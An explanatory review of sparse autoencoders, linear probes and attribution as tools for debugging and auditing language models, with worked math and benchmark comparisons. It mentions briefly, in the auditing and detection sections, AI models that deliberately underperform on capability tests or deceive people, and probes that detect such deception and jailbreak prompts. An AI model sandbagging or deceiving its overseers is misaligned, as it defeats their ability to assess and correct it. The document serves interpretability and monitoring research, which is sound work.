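# Sparse Autoencoder Features for Debugging and Auditing Neural Networks, Compared with Probes and Attribution

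## Background: how sparse autoencoders, probes and attribution work

Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and attribution are methods for examining the inside of a neural network. Researchers apply them mostly to language models, which generate text by predicting it one piece at a time. Developers can read every number inside such a model, but the numbers result from training, and nobody knows in advance what they mean. Developers therefore can't trace a false answer or a failure on an easy question to a line of code.

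A linear probe is a simple classifier that checks whether the model's internal state carries one chosen piece of information. Attribution estimates how much each input or internal part contributed to one output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate two-layer network that rewrites the internal state as a combination of a few entries from a very large list, and a person can name many of those entries. Probes and attribution are older and need little compute. An SAE takes far more compute to build, so its practical value depends on what investigators can find with it that they would otherwise miss.

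### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, all layers read from and add to a shared vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back to the stream. After the last layer, another linear map turns the stream into logits, which are scores for each possible next token.

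The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one could rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream without changing the model's behavior. Investigators therefore look for meaningful directions in the space of activations rather than meaningful individual coordinates. Many neurons (single computing units) also share the stream's dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain roughly 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

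### What debugging and auditing ask of a tool

Debugging starts from a prompt and a known bad output. The investigator wants to find out which internal variables produced that output and whether changing them removes the fault. A tool that only shows what is present in the activation is not enough for this.

An auditor has to find out whether a model has a problem that nobody has reported, such as deliberate underperformance on tests of its abilities. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warned in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that tests of inputs and outputs alone may miss such behaviour. The auditor's tool must therefore turn up possible problems that nobody thought to look for, in a form short enough to read. Causal evidence is needed only once there is a possible problem to test. Sharkey and colleagues argued that even shallow, correlational signals are useful before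 then, since an alarm that goes off both when a model recognises deception in a text and when it deceives someone will still catch the model's own deception.

### The sparse autoencoder

The original motivation for SAEs was the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference when only a few concepts are active at once.

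*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small artificial networks but left open how far it occurs in real ones, which researchers still dispute. If the superposition hypothesis is right, older techniques such as principal component analysis can't recover all the concepts, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. This limit led to interest in dictionaries with far more entries than dimensions. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used an SAE to recover readable features from a one-layer transformer, and in 2024 several laboratories scaled the method up.

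An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Let h be an activation with n numbers, and let the dictionary have M entries, with M much larger than n. Then:

f = σ(E h + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = D f + c  (decoder)

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds a vector b, and applies a function σ that sets low values to zero. The result f is a list of M strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in f has a direction, and these directions, d₁ to d_M, are the columns of a matrix D. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active entry by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector c to produce ĥ, its reconstruction of h. An entry, together with its direction and its strength on each token, is a *feature*, and the full set of features is the *dictionary*. Some papers write "latent" instead of "feature" to distinguish the learned entry from whatever the network itself represents. The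 *reconstruction error*, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the decoder fails to rebuild.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, save its activations at one layer, and adjust E, D, b and c to minimise the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared length of the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty on using many features, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Nobody supplies labels or says which concepts to look for.

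The main versions differ in how they keep f sparse. The early ones used the ReLU function for σ, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all strengths. Training can lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. To prevent this, researchers fix the directions at length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

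The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE underestimates the strengths of active features. This happens because the penalty increases with the strengths of these features as well as their number. For example, suppose a single feature of length 1 must reconstruct an activation of length 2 in the same direction. With feature strength f and penalty weight λ, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2, slightly below the correct value of 2.

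Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK version keeps the K largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. Recovery can't be measured this way in a real language model, because its true features aren't known.

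*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced the JumpReLU version, which gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty is L0, the number of active features. A tiny change in θ usually leaves this number the same, so the ordinary gradient is zero and training would never move the thresholds. The paper therefore uses an approximate gradient that is non-zero only for values close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK at equal sparsity. But features from the different versions were about equally interpretable, so better reconstruction does not guarantee more interpretable features.

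*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the many variants developed since. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a whole batch of activations. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions,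 its predictions worsened to the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstructions therefore leave out a lot of information, which an investigator who reads only the features doesn't see.

### How features get their labels

Training produces directions and strengths but no names for the features. *DECODE* (2026), a study of what goes wrong in automatic labelling, gives the typical size of a dictionary as 16,384 to 262,144 features. That is too many to label by hand, so language models write the *feature labels*, short descriptions of what each feature responds to.

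Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of the procedure. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. One feature fired on phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and its label describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. To score a label, they tested whether a language model could use it to tell which other excerpts would activate the feature. They estimated that writing labels costs about $200 per million features.

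A feature's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that a label based only on the strongest examples tends to be precise but too narrow, while examples drawn evenly from all activation strengths can produce a label too broad to be useful. Rarely active features are even harder to label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. This is a problem for auditors because a rare fault may well correspond to a rarely active feature.

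Most labels also describe only the input that activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose activating text had no simple description, but switching it on made the model produce words related to reputation. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that separately describes what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. An ordinary label therefore may not predict how editing a feature will change the model's behaviour.

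According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), practitioners often rely on these labels when they interpret a model or act on it. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating a label as a hypothesis and testing it on new examples, including near misses, because both labels and features can mislead.

### Linear probes

A probe needs a question and labelled examples. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model registers that a text is in French. She collects French and non-French sentences, runs the model on all of them, and saves one activation h from a chosen layer for each. She sets y = 1 for French and y = 0 for the rest. The probe is

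p = s(w · h + b)

where w · h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, b is a single number, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a loss that is small when the probe gives high probability to the right answer. The language model itself stays fixed throughout. The learned w is a direction in activation space, so it is the same kind of object as an SAE feature's direction, only the investigator decided beforehand what it should stand for.

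A *sparse probe* is a classifier of this type that uses only a few SAE features as inputs. Gao and colleagues used just one feature per probe to check whether the dictionary contained concepts they expected to find. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting a text's language, they fitted a probe to every feature separately and kept the best one.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two weaknesses of probes. First, an investigator can only find a concept that she has already defined well enough to label, which is a serious restriction in an audit. Second, a probe detects correlation, so the information it finds may be present in the activation without affecting the output. The probe may also rely on a quirk of its training sentences, so Sharkey and colleagues advise testing it on data that differ in kind from the training data. Shi and colleagues add that a linear probe can recover many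 properties of a text even from a network with random, untrained weights.

They also describe an experiment by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, which shows that a neuron can reliably detect something even when the model relies on that neuron very little. Single neurons in several language models detected French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

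### Attribution, ablation and steering

Attribution starts from one particular output. The investigator first turns it into a single number y, for instance the logit of the word the model chose minus the logit of the word it should have chosen. The gradient of y is a list of slopes, one for each coordinate of the input x, giving how fast y rises as that coordinate rises. Multiplying slope by change gives the attribution:

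A = ∇y · (x − x₀)

Here x₀ is a baseline, such as a blank or average input. A positive A means that moving from the baseline to the actual input raised y. In a language model, x can be the vector of one token, and the calculation then gives a score for each token in the prompt.

The same formula applies to activations inside the network. Let g be the gradient of y with respect to the activation h at some layer, and let h₀ be a baseline activation, which may be zero, an average, or the activation from a contrasting prompt. The attribution of the whole activation is g · (h − h₀). Because the residual stream is a sum, an investigator can also apply the formula to the contribution of one layer or one SAE feature. For feature i, the change is fᵢdᵢ, so the attribution is fᵢ(g · dᵢ).

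This is fast because one backward pass through the network computes the slopes for every component at once. But the result is a straight-line estimate, and the slope at the current point may not hold all the way to the baseline. Sharkey and colleagues note that the approximation is sometimes poor. They cite 2018 work in which some gradient-based methods produced attributions that depended neither on the model nor on the process that generated the data.

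*Ablation* measures the effect directly. The investigator removes a feature or direction, or sets it to its average, then runs the network again and compares the outputs. This captures the full effect, including the nonlinear part, but requires a new run for every component. In the examples Templeton and colleagues examined, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8, high enough to use attribution to shortlist components for ablation. Removing a component that the network normally uses may still change nothing if the network computes the same thing along another route.

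In *steering*, the investigator changes the activations while the model runs, either by adding a direction to them or by holding a feature at a chosen strength. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

If the investigator makes either kind of edit through an SAE by changing f and feeding the model the new reconstruction, she also discards the reconstruction error, and that alone may change the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that avoids this, h′ = h + D(f′ − f), where f′ is the edited list of strengths. It changes only the edited features and keeps the error. The new activation may still be one that the model would never produce on its own.

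### One activation, three tools

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the answers differ. Suppose a dictionary has three features: "legal text" with direction (1, 0), "French" with direction (0, 1), and "French legal text" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Three directions can't fit into two dimensions without overlap, so this is a small example of superposition. Given a French contract, the model produces the activation (1.2, 1.6).

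Infinitely many combinations of these directions add up to exactly this activation. All but two of them use all three features. The two exceptions are:

(1.2, 1.6) = 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1)

(1.2, 1.6) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8)

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so they differ only in sparsity. Using "legal text" and "French" takes two active features with a total strength of 2.8, while using "French legal text" takes one with a strength of 2. The single feature therefore has the lower penalty under both L0 (1 against 2) and L1 (2 against 2.8).

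If the encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, with no added constants, it computes 1.2 for "legal text", 1.6 for "French" and 2.0 for "French legal text". A plain ReLU would keep all three, and the decoder would return (2.4, 3.2), twice the right answer. TopK with K = 1 and JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1.7 both keep only the 2.0, so the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. A ReLU encoder that subtracts 1.7 from each value also sets the two unwanted features to zero, but it reduces "French legal text" from 2.0 to 0.3.

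None of this proves that the network has a concept of French legal text. It may well compute "legal" and "French" separately, and training would still favor the sparser description. Sparsity is an assumption about how networks represent things, and this activation is consistent with both possibilities.

Suppose a probe for French, trained on labelled sentences, has w = (0, 2) and b = −1.2. Then w · h + b = 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, and s(2) is about 0.88, so the probe gives an 88% probability that the text is French. On the same activation, the SAE's "French" feature is zero. Another feature in the dictionary carries the information, so an investigator who searched only for "French" would have missed it.

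To compute an attribution, the investigator first picks an output. Let y be the model's score for "contrat" as the next word, and suppose the rest of the network computes y as 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. Then y = 0.4 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). With a baseline of zero, the attribution of "French legal text" is 2 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.4. Ablating the feature reduces the activation to (0, 0) and y from 0.4 to 0, so the true effect is 0.4. The straight-line estimate is more than three times too large because y stops falling at zero. Steering the feature up to strength 4 moves the activation to (2.4, 3.2) and raises y to 1.8.

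The influences that attribution on features can reveal depend on the dictionary. Suppose the output is now the English word "hereby", and its gradient is (0.8, −0.6) because legal text makes the word more likely and French makes it less likely. The attribution of "French legal text" is then 2 × (0.48 − 0.48) = 0, so the only active feature in the dictionary appears to have no influence on "hereby". Under the two-feature description, "legal text" gets +0.96 and "French" gets −0.96, two real influences that cancel.

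Based on their review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the property is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of features would help with discovery or with comparisons across many questions. Computing requirements also favor starting with a probe. A probe takes one supervised fit per property, whereas Shi and colleagues report that a full open suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

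| | Sparse autoencoder | Linear probe | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Not needed for training | Needed | Not needed |
| Question chosen in advance | Not needed | Needed: which property to detect | Needed: which output to explain, against which baseline |
| Trained dictionary | Needed | Not needed, except for a sparse probe | Not needed, except for scores on SAE features |
| Specific output of the model | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
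| What it returns | A short list of active features with strengths, plus a reconstruction error | A probability that the property is present, and one direction | An estimated contribution, positive or negative, for each input or component |
| Result for (1.2, 1.6) | "French legal text" at strength 2 | 88% probability of French | 1.4 towards "contrat", 0 towards "hereby" |

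## Tests on labelled data: SAE features against linear probes as detectors

SAEs and linear probes are easiest to compare on detection, because the correct answers are known. Researchers train one classifier on raw activations and another on SAE features, using the same labelled texts, and check which one classifies new texts better. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector.

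SAE features were unlikely to beat linear probes on plentiful, clean data, because SAE training fixes the features before the detection task is chosen. Researchers hoped the features would help when data are scarce or noisy, or when the test is out-of-distribution, meaning the new texts differ in kind from the training texts. A linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can easily fit a quirk of its training texts. A sparse probe combines only a few SAE features, and if those represent real concepts, it should generalize better to new data.

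### Harmful intent in prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this hope in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). Their detector had to recognise prompts that ask for something harmful. The label depends only on the request, so a harmful prompt still counts as harmful when a jailbreak (text added to get around a model's refusals) gets the model to comply.

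The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. They also wrapped some prompts in instructions that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words in an alarming sentence. The out-of-distribution test used other collections, including one of prompts that look toxic but are not, and jailbreaks and wrapping instructions that the detectors had never seen. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

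Smith and colleagues read the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To give each prompt a single score, they mostly used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across the prompt's tokens. Reading only the token that closes the user's turn worked about as well.

The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution, so SAE features had almost no room to improve on it. The best single feature from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, was much worse and did not even fit the training data. Sparse probes with 2 to 50 features did far better. Most of the gap closed with about 5 or more features, although according to the researchers' summary, fitting the training data took roughly 20. These sparse probes were nearly perfect on new prompts similar to the training data. Out of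 distribution they were clearly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

One possible reason for the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe was that DeepMind had trained the SAEs on text that contained no conversations written by the chat model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on such conversations closed about half of the gap, and in some cases the best single feature then came close to matching the probe. Neither training new SAEs entirely on chat data nor adding the detector's own training prompts to the SAE's training data improved the results further.

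Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. This separates two possible causes of the loss, because a probe's score on the original activation splits into two parts:

w · h = w · ĥ + w · (h − ĥ)

A probe on ĥ can use every active feature at once, so it is no longer limited to a few. It lacks only the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. With the original SAE, going from h to ĥ lowered performance by only 0.0018 on in-distribution test prompts, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 after fine-tuning. So the reconstruction was missing part of what the linear probe used on unfamiliar prompts, and a researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed.

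The harmful-intent result covers one concept in one model, on a task that a linear probe solves almost perfectly. Before training any detector, the researchers had also used SAE features to find and remove some misleading formatting cues, which helped the linear probe too. They cite a similar outcome at Apollo Research, where linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The harmful-intent result contributed to DeepMind's decision to lower the priority of SAE research.

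### A test across 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for tasks with more room for improvement. They gathered 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, some of them hard. One task is to judge whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page, and another is to judge whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

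For each dataset, the SAE classifier used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The five baselines, the simpler methods that an SAE has to beat, all used the raw activations: ordinary logistic regression (the linear probe), logistic regression after compressing the activations to their main directions, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

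With this many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe will come out on top somewhere by luck. Suppose a researcher trains 20 SAE probes that all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and the test set measures each with an independent error of about 0.01. The best of the 20 will then score about 0.92 on average and appear to beat a baseline whose true value is 0.91. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded only how that method did on separate test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added:

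benefit of SAEs = test AUROC (winner among baselines and SAE probes) − test AUROC (winner among baselines)

A lucky validation score can't inflate the result, because the test data are new. The result also shows whether SAE probes improve a toolkit that already contains the standard methods, which is what a practitioner would want to know. It can be negative, since an SAE probe may score best in validation and then do worse on the test data than the standard method it replaced.

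With up to 1,024 balanced and correctly labelled training examples, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test performance nevertheless fell slightly when SAE probes were in the running. The more interesting conditions were the difficult ones:

- **Scarce data.** The researchers cut the training set to various sizes, down to two examples.
- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
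- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation labels are then wrong too and can't pick a winner fairly, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.
- **Distribution shift.** On eight datasets they changed the test texts, for example by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Here too they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression.

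SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, even though they scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets in some settings. Logistic regression generalised better than SAE probes under distribution shift. Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, later ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

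I give this study more weight than the harmful-intent test because it is broader, though its choice of layer favours the baselines. The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and some concepts may have cleaner SAE features at another layer. In the main experiments they also read only the last token of each text, which matters a great deal for the positive results below.

### AxBench: finding the right feature

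Both of these studies used labelled examples to choose the features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) showed in *AxBench* that choosing a feature by looking up the concept among the feature labels gives worse results. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B from Gemma Scope's published feature labels, so each concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The negative examples were ordinary responses and, in the test data, some harder cases that used a related word in a different sense.

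Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, was narrowly the strongest detector. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the result as a direction. Wu and colleagues also used many of the methods for steering. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three.

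| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Attribution (integrated gradients) | 0.426 | not tested |
| Attribution (input × gradient) | 0.246 | not tested |

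The two SAE rows in the detection column use the same dictionaries. With 144 labelled examples per concept, Wu and colleagues could usually find one feature that detected the concept fairly well, but the feature whose label named the concept was often a poor detector. Much of the SAE's deficit on this benchmark therefore comes from the feature labels. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labelling, which they say leans towards individual words and misses more abstract concepts. The word-count score is also a reason for caution, because a classifier that never looks inside the model did almost as well as the best single feature. Many of these concepts must therefore be recognisable from vocabulary alone.

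The attribution scores are strange, because a detector with no information would score about 0.5. A score of 0.246 means that texts with the concept usually ranked below texts without it. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations, used gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to its output, and treated those contributions as evidence that the concept was present. But attribution is meant to explain what drove a particular output. I read these scores as a sign that the benchmark uses attribution for a task it doesn't fit, and they are weak evidence about its value in debugging.

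The linear probe was a far better detector than the label-chosen SAE feature but a worse direction for steering, and choosing SAE features by their detection score did not improve steering either. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that the SAE's poor steering score also depends on how the features are labelled. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and steered Gemma 2 9B with them. The results came close to those of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 on AxBench, but stayed below prompting. Their procedure keeps only concepts for which the dictionary has a good match, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list. Some features therefore steer well when properly labelled, but it remains unclear whether a dictionary has a good feature for a given concept.

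### Positive results, pooling and the choice of baseline

Other researchers have found SAE features to be the better detectors. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used Gemma Scope features for tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. They summed each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these binary values. The classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8 and beat both a word-count method and a probe on the last token's activation. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that belong to the class with the share of the class that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.

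*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (October 2024), reported an earlier positive result, which it described as preliminary, for detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. Max-pooled features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on prompts written by a language model, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or converted into a text encoding, where they reached an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. DeepMind looked for this kind of out-of-distribution advantage but did not find it. The SAE in the Anthropic study had an unusual advantage because the researchers had trained it on extra biology text.

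Both studies pooled the SAE features over the whole text, but the baselines had no equally good way to do so. Gallifant and colleagues gave the baseline only the last token's activation, which contains only as much about the earlier text as the model carried forward. Bricken and colleagues tried max-pooling the raw activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens. If a feature stands for phone numbers, its maximum shows whether a phone number occurs anywhere in the text, but a single coordinate has no such meaning, so its maximum is hard to use. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that pooling raw activations this way works poorly.

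They then built a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns where in the text to look. With hₜ as the activation at token t, it computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Training finds two directions, q and v. The direction q sets the weight aₜ of each token, with the weights summing to 1, and v scores each token for the property, as an ordinary linear probe would. The probe can therefore put most of the weight on one relevant phrase in a long text.

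On 60 of the datasets, max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either the last token or pooling, including attention pooling for the baselines, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing a method that uses the whole text with one that uses a single token.

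Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against explaining the entire disagreement this way. Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both pooled SAE features, so pooling itself can't explain why their results differ. The experiment with attention pooling shows that the choice of baseline affects the result within one study. Showing that it explains the difference between the two studies would require running both comparisons with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

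*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier on SAE features and on raw activations from Gemma 2 2B, using the same eight text-classification datasets for both. On this familiar data, the TopK SAE's features and the raw activations tied at 92.21% accuracy, and SAE features did not beat raw activations in any of the paper's comparisons.

Prompting, like pooling, can improve the baselines. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) adds a prompt about the task before reading the activations, which makes ordinary probes significantly more accurate on moderation, question answering and sentiment. The method needs no dictionary, but it requires running the model on modified text.

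Nearly all of this evidence comes from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, models released in 2024, and even the 2026 comparison used Gemma 2 2B. The same tests could now be run on newer models, because *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, including an instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters.

### Personal data at Rakuten

One SAE detector has gone into commercial use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped build the system, so the paper is a vendor's account of its own work.

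Goodfire could not train the detectors on real customers' data for privacy reasons, so it trained them on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones. A separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and a classifier labels each token as personal data or not, using either the model's activations or its SAE features. Goodfire tried several classifiers on each type of input and kept the best. It also tested attention probes after tuning them extensively.

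The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than any other probes, and their performance dropped less between synthetic and real messages. They also did better when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels. The main exception was English-only data, where probes on raw activations did better. Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because the shift in data was larger, the dictionary was smaller relative to the activations, the task concerned single tokens, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. Goodfire had trained its SAE partly on Japanese text, so the features may have added knowledge that a few synthetic examples could not supply.

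The SAE probes outperformed other probes, but a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched them when a detection had to cover the item exactly, and beat them when covering half of the item was enough. Goodfire also reports that the SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, against 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find the data, and that it cost 10 to 500 times less than large models with comparable accuracy. Those benefits come mostly from reading activations rather than from the SAE. A linear probe on the same small Llama model would cost just as little.

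The company that built the SAEs reports that their features beat carefully tuned probes out of distribution on at least one practical task. It would be very useful for another group to repeat the comparison on public data.

### Why sparse probes generalised worse

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for their negative result. A probe may learn the property itself, cues that track the property only in data like the training data, or noise specific to the training examples. Noise can't be the main problem here, because the sparse probes were nearly perfect on new prompts like those in the training data. They must have relied more than the linear probe did on cues that failed on other kinds of data.

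Perhaps the model does not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary would need many features to express it. Smith and colleagues also consider a milder version of this idea, in which the category is fuzzy and depends on the labellers' values. But then it is surprising that a single direction generalised almost perfectly.

The dictionary may instead have learned the right concepts imprecisely. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear example when testing for texts that contain the phrase "living room". One feature detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who read the label "mentions of living rooms" would have had no reason to expect this failure.

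Some of the necessary directions may also be missing from the dictionary. DeepMind's probes on the reconstruction support this, since they lost 0.048 out of distribution even with every feature available. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found that adding the reconstruction error to the features closed the gap to raw activations wherever the features had done worse. The error alone performed about as well as the features. The researchers suspect that shrinkage leaves a remnant of each feature in the error, but they did not test this.

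Finally, an SAE has features for misleading cues as well as real ones, and the training of a sparse probe does not favor the real ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by having a language model rank features by relevance and dropping the low-ranked ones. This raised the out-of-distribution AUROC on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. The gains were small compared with the loss caused by the distribution shift, so misleading features explain only part of that loss.

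Smith and colleagues guess that a mixture of these causes is responsible. The main cause affects how much the method can improve, because better training might fix imprecise or missing features but would not fix a mismatch between human categories and the model's own concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives some reason for optimism about training. It replaces the SAE's one-pass encoder with an algorithm that searches for a good sparse combination for each activation separately, and this method did better than probes on raw activations. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) suggests that sparsity itself is not a handicap. In that paper, a probe with 151 neuron-based inputs reached an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.880 for a dense probe.

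### Known concepts and unknown ones

Defenders of SAEs can object that these experiments test the wrong thing, because each starts with a concept that somebody has already defined and labelled, while SAEs are supposed to help when nobody has done so. A dictionary that listed the model's own concepts perfectly might still be less accurate than a probe at recognising a category that people made up. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

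The objection is fair, but the results are still relevant to an audit. Smith and colleagues point out that investigators want to find things like harmful intent, and that a dictionary that fails to isolate them is less useful, whatever the reason. An auditor without labelled examples also can't fit a sparse probe to 20 features, or try every feature and keep the best. She has to read the features' labels and examine features one at a time. The results closest to her situation are therefore the weakest in these studies: the single feature that could not fit DeepMind's training data, and the score of 0.695 for features chosen by label in AxBench.

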